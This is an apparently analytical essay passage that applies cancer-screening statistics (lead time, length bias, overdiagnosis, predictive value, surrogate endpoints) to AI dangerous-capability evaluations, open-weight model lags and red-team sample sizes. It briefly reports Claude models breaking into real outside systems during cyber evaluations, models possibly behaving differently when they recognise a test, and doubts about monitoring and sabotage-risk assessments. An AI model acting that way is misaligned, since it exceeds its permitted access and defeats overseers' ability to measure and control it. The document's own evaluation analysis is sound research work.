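An earlier British trial, published in 1968, had a similar result. One group of men had a chest X-ray every six months for three years, and the other had one at the start and one at the end. Five-year survival was 23% for patients with cancers found by the screening X-rays and 6% for patients in the comparison group. Lung cancer killed 62 of the 29,723 screened men and 59 of the 25,311 men in the comparison group, or about 21 and 23 per 10,000.

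Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, looked for the same pattern in cancer statistics as a whole. They compared changes in five-year survival over time with changes in death rates and found little relationship between them. The changes in survival seemed mainly to reflect changes in how doctors diagnosed cancer. The researchers still considered five-year survival a valid way to compare treatments in a randomised trial.

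Lichtenberg, in a paper with the same main title, objected that they had not allowed for changes in incidence. If treatment improves while more people get a cancer, survival can rise without the death rate falling. After controlling for incidence, Lichtenberg found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality in American and Australian data. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, made a similar argument and proposed dividing mortality by incidence.

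This adjustment makes sense if incidence rose because more people smoked, but not if doctors did more testing. Suppose 200 people a year are diagnosed with a cancer and 100 die of it, so the ratio of deaths to diagnoses is 0.5. Screening then adds 100 people whose tumours would never have caused them problems. The ratio falls to 0.33, although 100 people still die. Rising survival may well reflect better treatment, but survival figures alone can't show that it does.

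### Lead time in AI warnings

Open-weight models are AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor all the users, block them or withdraw the models, and users can often remove the safety training. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, an attacker no longer needs access to a company's system. The AI equivalent of lead time is the period from an evaluator's alarm about a capability until an open-weight model has it. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for a similar period, from the first demonstration of a capability until many people have access to it.

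Suppose one evaluator flags a capability in month 0 and another flags the same capability in month 12. An open-weight model acquires it in month 18, and attackers then use it ten times a month. The early alarm gives 18 months' warning and the late one gives six. No attacks happen in the year after the early alarm, but they begin six months after the late one. As with five-year survival, the early alarm looks better only because we start counting from an earlier date. If nobody acts on either alarm, there are 120 attacks by month 30 in both cases.

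A fair measure is the harm in each calendar period, counted from a start date that the testing cannot change. In the example, that means counting attacks from month 0 for both evaluators. In a real comparison, the start date could be the day a testing rule took effect.

Evaluators can reply that early warning is the purpose of their work and shouldn't be called a bias. They are right if a safeguard exists that works better when started sooner. How much harm the extra year prevents depends on the safeguard. The table below continues the example, assuming that defenders work at a steady rate and that attacks fall in proportion to the work done.

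| Response | Attacks by month 30, early alarm | Attacks by month 30, late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard exists | 120 | 120 |
| 3-month fix, begun at the alarm | 0 | 0 |
| 12-month fix, begun at the alarm | 0 | 15 |
| 24-month fix, begun at the alarm | About 8 | 60 |
| 12-month fix, begun at the first attack | 60 | 60 |

The extra year prevents attacks only in the third and fourth rows. Let *H*(*w*) be the total harm over the fixed period when the warning lasts *w* months, including any harm that the response causes. An extra *x* months of warning help only if *H*(*w* + *x*) is smaller than *H*(*w*). For that to happen, the alarm has to lead someone to start a safeguard sooner than they otherwise would, and the safeguard has to be further along when the attacks would have come. The harm this prevents must also exceed the harm from starting early, such as a longer period in which restrictions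 hinder legitimate security work.

Colonoscopy meets this condition for bowel cancer. UKCTOCS could not show that ovarian cancer screening does.

### How much warning evaluators can give now

If evaluators wait to raise the alarm until a closed model (one available only through its developer) has the full capability, they can't give much more warning than the time open-weight models take to catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that lag at four to seven months for cyberattack skills in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI describes the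 lag as preparation time for defenders.

Later estimates are similar. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months before. The lag looks shorter for general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag at release is the relevant figure for measuring warning time.

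The choice of test also affects the estimate. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can train towards public tests, which would make the lag on those tests look too short.

The current lag is therefore far too short to allow an 18-month warning. To warn that early, evaluators would have to recognise a capability from partial signs or forecast it. They can gain some time by testing models before release because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score privately first.

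An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that if restricting access can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, making society more resilient should be the priority. This fits the example, where extra warning prevented attacks only when defenders used it. But some safeguards take longer than a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. Defending against such attacks means getting fixes to users faster, and if that requires new ways of working, an alarm a year earlier could make a real difference.

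Events so far make it hard to tell whether defenders used their warning well. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept that view but admitted being nervous about it. The quiet weeks might mean that defenders had used the time since April to repair their systems, or that the capability was less dangerous than people feared. The length of the warning doesn't help decide between these explanations.

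### Length bias in AI testing

Evaluators mostly test models around the time of release, so their tests are periodic too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that arguments for a model's safety often assume evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability develops. That assumption is reasonable for a capability that grows slowly. If a developer releases a model every three months, and a capability takes a year to go from first signs to practical use, testers have about four chances to notice it. If the capability takes only one month, the chance that a test falls in that month is one in three.

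AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability since its testing began. Evaluators can still catch such a jump when they test the finished model, but they get no warning before then.

Models can also become more capable after release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the model's developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted a better coding agent but also got a model that was very good at finding security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2, which was already free to download. If they had not released the result publicly, evaluators would have had no occasion to test it. New tools,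 such as software that lets an existing model work on an attack for longer, could have a similar effect.

So the capabilities that evaluators catch in advance are disproportionately the slow-growing ones, which leave the most time to respond. Averaging the warning time for those would overstate how much warning to expect for the next capability. The parallel with cancer is imperfect, because fast-growing tumours tend to be deadlier, whereas a capability that appears suddenly leaves less time to prepare but isn't necessarily more harmful than one that appears gradually.

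Screening programmes can measure part of what they miss by counting cancers that cause symptoms between tests. AI evaluators could likewise count the dangerous capabilities that attackers, users or outside researchers discovered first, and include them in the average warning time as cases with no warning.

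## Overdiagnosis and false positives: findings that would not have led to harm

Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else before they cause any symptoms. Periodic tests are more likely to catch these tumours than faster-growing ones, but finding them can't help the patient. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a test finds a real condition that would never have caused harm. A false positive is a result that indicates a condition the patient doesn't have. If a man's blood test is a false positive for cancer, further tests will find nothing wrong, but if his cancer is overdiagnosed, a biopsy will confirm it and a surgeon may remove an organ that would never have troubled him.

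In the earlier formula for harm averted, *D*, the number of correct findings, includes overdiagnosed cases but not false positives. For an overdiagnosed case, *h*, the harm it would have led to, is zero.

Doctors can rarely tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed. When a treated patient stays well, the treatment may have saved her life, or she may never have needed it. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing populations, when a screened group has more diagnoses than a similar unscreened group and some of that excess remains however long they follow both groups.

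### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but clinics began offering cheap ultrasound scans of it as well. By 2011 the incidence of thyroid cancer was 15 times what it had been in 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening* reports that doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people that year. The great majority had papillary cancer, which has a ten-year survival rate of 98.6%.

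*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that incidence rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 as public concern about overdiagnosis grew. Mortality hardly changed over this period, though it should have fallen if the scans had caught dangerous tumours in time. People with high incomes had more scans, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, while people with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers used as a check, people with high incomes had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. This suggests that their extra thyroid cancer diagnoses came from the scanning.

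*A decade of thyroidology* summarises work by Ahn and colleagues, who compared regions of the country. Doctors diagnosed more thyroid cancer in regions where more people had scans, but mortality was low and did not change.

None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, and one study suggests that testing less may have done harm. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, which covers 434,228 patients, reports that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, after diagnoses had fallen. The researchers ask whether doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients. But a death rate calculated among patients also rises when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, because the remaining patients are sicker on average.

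### Neuroblastoma in infants

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve tissue, seemed to be the one childhood cancer that screening could defeat. About 90% of children who fall ill with it have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and doctors cure about 90% of those they diagnose before 18 months of age (Woods, 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*). Kyoto began testing the urine of six-month-old babies in 1973. Survival among patients there rose from 17.1% to 72.2% (Katanoda, 2016, *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*). Japan began testing nationwide in the 1980s, and in 1997 the program reached 1.04 million infants, 87% of the total (*Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*).

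But many neuroblastomas in infants shrink and disappear without treatment. Suppose 100 children a year fall ill and 17 survive. If screening adds 200 babies whose tumours would have vanished anyway, 217 of 300 patients survive, or 72%. Screening could have produced the whole improvement in Kyoto this way without saving any children.

Quebec and six German states also screened infants for neuroblastoma, and researchers compared the results with those from areas where screening was uncommon. *Population Screening for Cancer in High-Income Settings* reports that diagnoses of small tumours became three to four times as common, while advanced disease stayed at its old level and deaths fell no faster than elsewhere. The test mostly found tumours that regress, and many of the lethal ones appear after 18 months of age. Studies of Japan's programme reached different conclusions about its effect on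 deaths, and *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* reports that the government stopped it in 2003, citing possible overdiagnosis and the lack of evidence that it saved lives.

### Prostate cancer: fewer deaths and overdiagnosis together

A test that leads to overdiagnosis can still be useful. In the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), researchers assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 to two groups and invited only one of them to have regular blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate produces. Most centres tested the invited men every four years and took a biopsy if the PSA level was above 3 nanograms per millilitre.

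After nine years, doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 8.2% of the screened group and 4.8% of the control group, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. Deaths from the disease were about 20% lower with screening. The reduction was similar at 16 years, with a mortality ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.72 to 0.89), as *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* reports. Preventing one death took 570 invitations to screening and 18 extra diagnoses at 16 years, compared with 742 and 26 at 13 years.

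The investigators published their 23-year results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025. The relative reduction in deaths had shrunk to 13% (ratio 0.87, interval 0.80 to 0.95), but the absolute benefit had grown because more men had reached the age at which prostate cancer kills. One death was now prevented for every 456 men invited to screening and every 12 extra diagnoses.

Those extra diagnoses are partly lead time. Some cancers in the control group had not yet been diagnosed, and the gap between the groups narrows as they are. The excess that remains after decades is overdiagnosis, and *Screening for Prostate Cancer* gives one estimate of close to 50%. The trade-off also depends on how doctors screen. The Gothenburg trial, which tested men every two years, found about 30% fewer deaths after 22 years, with nine extra diagnoses for each death prevented. The British CAP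 trial, which invited men to a single test, found no clear reduction after ten years (ratio 0.96, interval 0.85 to 1.08).

Whether preventing one death justifies 12 extra diagnoses depends on how doctors treat the men they diagnose. Surgery can leave a man incontinent or impotent. If doctors instead monitor a low-risk tumour and operate only when it grows, an overdiagnosed man suffers much less harm, and the same test is easier to justify.

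### How many alarms are true

A test's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true, depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of subjects with the condition,

positive predictive value = *p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

If 1.2% of 100,000 people have cancer, a test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99.55% will correctly flag 480 of the 1,200 people with cancer and wrongly flag about 445 of the 98,800 without it. About 52% of the positives are therefore true, the same proportion as in the NHS-Galleri trial. If the specificity were 95%, there would be 4,940 false positives, and only 9% of all positives would be true.

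Even the 52% figure counts every confirmed cancer as a success, including any that would never have caused harm. In Pulse's *Blood test to detect 50 types of cancer*, Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research warned that finding more early cancers can reflect overdiagnosis.

If five of 50 hypothetical AI models are dangerous, an evaluation with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% will flag, on average, 4.5 of the five dangerous models and nine of the 45 others, so only one alarm in three is true. This share is low mostly because dangerous models are scarce. If 25 of the 50 were dangerous, 82% of the alarms from the same test would be true. Alarms therefore become more credible as models become more capable, even if nobody improves the evaluations.

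Evaluators don't know any of these three numbers for real models, so the predictive value of an actual alarm could be well above or below one in three.

### The same errors in AI testing

A false positive in AI testing is a finding that a model has a dangerous capability when it lacks that capability in practice. The model might reproduce an attack on a known software flaw because the solution was in its training data, then fail on a new flaw. It might describe a laboratory method correctly but leave out the details a novice would need.

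Overdiagnosis means that the capability is real but leads to no harm. Attackers may be unwilling or unable to use it. Criminals who already make money from stolen passwords may have no use for a sophisticated new attack, and someone who wants to make a poison may have instructions but no way to get the ingredients. The same help may also be available elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other models, search engines or textbooks. If an equally capable model is free to download, a new model's marginal risk may be zero. Commentators have called OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 possible false alarms, which could mean overdiagnosis or false positives.

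A model's marginal risk depends on what other companies do, whereas a harmless tumour stays harmless whatever doctors do for other patients. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models and attackers use whichever has the weakest filters. If one company improves its filters, attackers move to the other two, so each company can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is nil. Yet if all three improved their filters together, the attacks might stop. An evaluator who dismisses a finding because of what other companies offer may be right about that company's decision but overlook attacks that the companies might stop by acting together.

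Whether a finding would have led to harm also depends on how much time passes. A slow prostate tumour that would never trouble a man of 80 might kill a man of 55. Similarly, a capability that nobody can exploit today may become useful when some missing piece of equipment gets cheaper, and an open-weight model will still be in circulation then.

Some attackers also appear to be interested in using AI to develop biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for this purpose. A blocked attempt doesn't show that the attacker would otherwise have succeeded.

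### Why AI evaluators have no biopsy

Doctors can usually check a positive screening result with further tests, as they did in NHS-Galleri. A pathologist who sees cancer cells under a microscope can rule out a false positive but not overdiagnosis, because harmless and dangerous tumours often look alike.

Cyberattack comes closest to having a decisive test. When Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser, no further test was needed to show that it could. In biology, the decisive test would be to make a weapon, which evaluators cannot do, so they rely on written answers or on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

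The situation is worse for loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

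Repeating an imperfect test can reduce false positives. In the example of 50 models, suppose testers give each flagged model a second test that is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors. Then 69% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, compared with 33% of those flagged by the first test. But two question sets can easily share a weakness, such as answers that have leaked into the training data, and then the second result adds little.

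Screening can also tolerate a huge number of false alarms when the second stage takes little effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber evaluations. The widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flags, but reviewing a wrongly flagged transcript takes only a little computing time, while a wrongly flagged patient may need a biopsy. Anthropic's confidence that it missed nothing still depends on how reliably Claude can spot harmful actions by other Claude models.

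Anthropic could have missed something, since its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, after coming across more transcripts while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

### What a clean result proves

How much reassurance a clean result gives depends on how rare the problem is and how many times testers looked for it. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it gives none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this to calculate how often an unsafe model would pass:

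| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Both are large enough to detect a model that gives harmful answers once in 100 prompts, but far too small to detect one that does so once in 10,000.

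If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That may be low enough for insults or bad tax advice, but it is much less reassuring for weapons, because an attacker can keep asking. At a rate of 0.57%, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

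Kaur rejects the conclusion that such tests are worthless. If the rate of harmful answers is either one in 100 or one in 200, a clean run of 520 prompts, with no harmful answers, multiplies the odds of the lower rate by nearly 14. Even a run with one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. If the rate is either one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, a clean run raises the odds of the lower rate by less than 3%, whereas one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

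These calculations make real tests look better than they are, for two reasons. First, benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent. If they come in groups of 25 whose results are even mildly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), 520 prompts provide only as much information as roughly 150 independent ones. Second, benchmark prompts differ from what real users ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another far more than they resembled the queries. Those were ordinary queries, however, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match what attackers ask.

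Skilled red-teamers can do better than a long list of prompts, provided that their attacks succeed much more often against dangerous models than against safe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert makes 100 attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

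To learn the first of those percentages, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that figure, nobody can say how far to trust a clean result. Even with it, a clean result may mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test.

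METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims depend on this missing figure. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, which had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident in the model without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. It therefore relied partly on outcomes, although a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about a rare catastrophe.

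The next dispute concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic acknowledged that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk had there been one. The equivalent in screening is a patient who is probably healthy, judging by evidence other than the test.

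That review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

A second part of the same report may contain a missed case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the evaluation missed a real case that would probably have done no harm, as a cancer test might miss a tumour that was never going to grow.

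### What false alarms cost

Users who mean no harm bear most of the burden of false alarms. Suppose a test result leads a developer to filter biology questions, and ten of the million people who ask them are planning an attack. If the filter stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate users, some of whom may be working on vaccines. Developers bear some of the burden too. Amodei counts Anthropic's biological safeguards among its very commercially costly decisions.

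These costs are easy to overlook because a false alarm can feel like a success. Newman and Kohn describe an American survey in which 38% of people reported at least one false-positive screening test. More than 40% of them called the experience very scary or the scariest time of their lives, yet 98% of them were glad they had been tested. Similarly, a developer that restricts a harmless model will see no attacks and may credit the restrictions.

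The usual reply is that preventing one catastrophe would justify many false alarms. To see when this is true, suppose that restricting any of the 50 models costs $10 million in lost benefits and blocked research, and that restricting a dangerous one removes 40% of its harm. Acting on all 13.5 alarms would cost $135 million and reduce the harm from 4.5 dangerous models. Restricting all 50 models without testing them would cost $500 million. The table shows the harm prevented minus the cost of the restrictions, excluding the cost of testing.

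| Average harm from a dangerous model | Restrict flagged models | Restrict every model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $45 million | −$500 million + $200 million = −$300 million |
| $1 billion | $1.67 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $17.9 billion | $19.5 billion |

The reply is right for a wide range of stakes, because acting on every alarm is worthwhile once the average harm exceeds $75 million, even though two alarms in three are false. Overdiagnosis can change whether acting is worthwhile, because it lowers the average harm. If nine out of ten dangerous models would never have led to any harm, an average harm of $1 billion falls to $100 million, and most of the net benefit disappears.

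The last row weakens the argument that high stakes justify evaluations. When the stakes exceed about $1.8 billion per dangerous model, restricting every model is better than restricting only the flagged ones, because the test misses one dangerous model in ten. High enough stakes therefore justify safeguards for every model, whatever its test result. But they don't justify a safeguard that doesn't work. If attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model, the 40% falls to zero and every restriction is a loss.

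Kaur applies similar reasoning to clean results. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying release unnecessarily, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, a clean result must cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold before release makes sense. That takes 915 prompts for a harmful rate of one in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000.

A developer can often reverse its response to a false alarm more easily than a surgeon can. It can lift a filter after a month, whereas a patient whose thyroid has been removed needs hormone tablets for life. This is a reason to act early on doubtful alarms with safeguards that are easy to remove, much as doctors now monitor low-risk prostate tumours.

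False alarms also affect how people respond to later alarms. Hospital staff who hear constant false alarms from bedside monitors can become slower to react to real emergencies, which is known as alarm fatigue. If a developer similarly came to ignore half of its alarms at random, the net benefit in the $1 billion case would fall from $1.67 billion to about $830 million, even though the test would be just as accurate.

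## Surrogate endpoints: when an intermediate measure can stand in for the outcome

An alarm is worth acting on only if the response prevents enough harm, and measuring that directly is slow. A screening trial that counts deaths needs tens of thousands of people and usually takes one to two decades, and by then the test may be obsolete. Researchers therefore want to count something that happens sooner, such as late-stage diagnoses, and infer the effect on deaths. AI evaluators depend even more on such surrogate endpoints, because they have almost nothing but intermediate measures.

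A plausible surrogate can be badly wrong. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In the late 1980s, researchers tested these drugs in a randomised trial of more than 1,700 patients and found that the treatment increased deaths.

### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a paper on heart disease trials, breaks the definition into four conditions. For cancer screening, with late-stage diagnosis as the surrogate, they are:

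- Screening changes the number of deaths from the cancer.
- Screening changes the number of late-stage diagnoses.
- People with a late-stage diagnosis are more likely to die of the cancer.
- Once we know a person's stage at diagnosis, knowing which group of the trial they were in does not help predict whether they will die of it.

The last condition means that screening must affect deaths only by changing the stage at diagnosis. The heart drugs failed the equivalent condition, since they must have harmed patients in some way other than through the extra beats. A screening test would fail this condition if it mostly found cancers that are deadly at every stage. It would also fail if it found tumours when they were smaller but at the same stage, and surgery then worked better, because deaths would fall without any change in the surrogate.

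Researchers can rarely confirm that the condition holds. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, consider it essentially impossible to verify that screening affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that data can also appear to meet the condition when another factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

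In practice, researchers mostly look at correlations, and two kinds are easy to confuse. Stage at diagnosis is strongly correlated with death across patients, because people with late-stage cancer die of it more often. But this doesn't show that moving diagnoses to an earlier stage saves lives. To show that, researchers need a correlation of effects across trials, meaning that the trials in which screening prevented more late-stage cancers should also be those in which it prevented more deaths. A large trial supplies thousands of data points for the correlation across patients but only one for the correlation across trials.

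### The evidence from 57 screening trials

Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025), in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, collected every randomised screening trial they could find that reported both late-stage cancers and deaths. Across the 57 trials, some dating from the 1960s, the correlation between the effect on late-stage incidence and the effect on mortality was 0.69 (interval 0.47 to 0.84). It was 0.58 for bowel cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.91 for lung cancer. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one effect that goes with variation in the other, which is about 47% for all cancers combined and 83% for lung cancer.

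On average, screening reduced late-stage cancers by 13% and deaths by 12%. Rebolj and colleagues also checked how well the effect on late-stage cancers predicted the effect on deaths. In 56 of 61 comparisons, the observed effect on deaths fell within the confidence interval for the effect on late-stage cancers, but many of those intervals were wide, which made agreement easier. Among the 19 comparisons in which late-stage cancers had clearly fallen, the prediction was correct in 16.

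A related measure, the share of cancers that doctors find at a late stage, had a much weaker correlation with mortality (0.30). The table uses six of the trials to show why. Each figure is the ratio of the screened group to the control group, so 0.80 means 20% fewer in the screened group.

| Trial | Number of late-stage cancers | Share of cancers found late | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
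| National Lung Screening Trial (CT scans) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| ERSPC (prostate) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Mayo Lung Project (X-rays) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| CAP (prostate) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Shanghai (liver) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Qidong (liver) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.01 |

(For the two prostate trials, "late" means a high-grade tumour, one that looks aggressive under the microscope.)

In the Mayo and CAP trials, the share of cancers found at a late stage fell by 24% and 37%, although the number of such cancers barely changed. Overdiagnosis can lower this share by adding harmless cancers to the total, which also raises survival figures. Both measures lose the protection of randomisation because they count only people with a diagnosis.

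### Why liver cancer did not fit

In the Qidong trial, which screened 5,581 high-risk people in China, late-stage liver cancers fell by 46% but deaths did not fall. Rebolj and colleagues attribute this to the disease, since even people with stage I liver cancer had a very poor prognosis, and fewer than 10% of patients in either group survived two years. Excluding this trial raises the correlation for all cancers from 0.69 to 0.78.

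Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, give a simple model that makes the point precisely. Let *F*ₗ be the share of late-stage patients who die of the cancer, *F*ₑ the share of early-stage patients who do, and *r* the number of early-stage cancers for every late-stage one in the control group. If screening helps only by moving cancers from late to early, their model reduces to

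fall in deaths = fall in late-stage cancers × (*F*ₗ − *F*ₑ) ÷ (*F*ₗ + *r* × *F*ₑ)

For lung cancer, they assume that 90% of late-stage and 10% of early-stage patients die, and that there is one early cancer for every two late ones. A 20% fall in late-stage cancers then reduces deaths by 17%. For liver cancer, they assume that 95% of late-stage and 85% of early-stage patients die, and that there are three early cancers for every four late ones. The same 20% fall then reduces deaths by only 1%.

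The Shanghai liver trial complicates this explanation. Its shift toward early-stage diagnosis was almost the same as Qidong's, but the screened group had 37% fewer deaths than the control group, with a wide confidence interval for the ratio (0.41 to 0.98). Two trials with conflicting results are a weak basis for any conclusion about liver cancer. Still, finding a cancer earlier won't reduce deaths if doctors cannot treat it successfully at an early stage.

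Rebolj and colleagues conclude that late-stage incidence cannot yet reliably replace mortality for all cancers. One reason is that a surrogate is most useful after screening has ended and before the deaths have accumulated, but only 14 of the 57 trials reported stage at that point. Another is that the result depends on how "late" is defined. Two earlier meta-analyses used many of the same trials and reached opposite conclusions, partly because one counted breast cancers as late only from stage III and the other from stage II.

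### Can a correlation across trials validate a surrogate?

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, who also co-authored the meta-analysis, now think this kind of correlation is a poor way to judge a surrogate. They simulated trials of realistic size under three assumptions. When screening saved lives entirely by moving cancers to an earlier stage, so that the surrogate was perfect, the correlation averaged only 0.61. When screening had no effect on stage or deaths, it averaged 0.63. When screening reduced late-stage cancers but prevented no deaths, so that the surrogate was useless, it still averaged 0.41, and 0.67 for lung cancer. The 0.69 from the real trials is therefore weak evidence that late-stage incidence is a good surrogate.

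The correlation appears even without a real effect because chance affects both measures in the same direction. Suppose the control group of a trial happens to include more people with fast-growing tumours. It will have more late-stage cancers and more deaths than the screened group, even if screening has no effect. In another trial, the screened group will happen to include more of these people. Plotted together, the two trials make it look as if preventing late-stage cancer prevents death.

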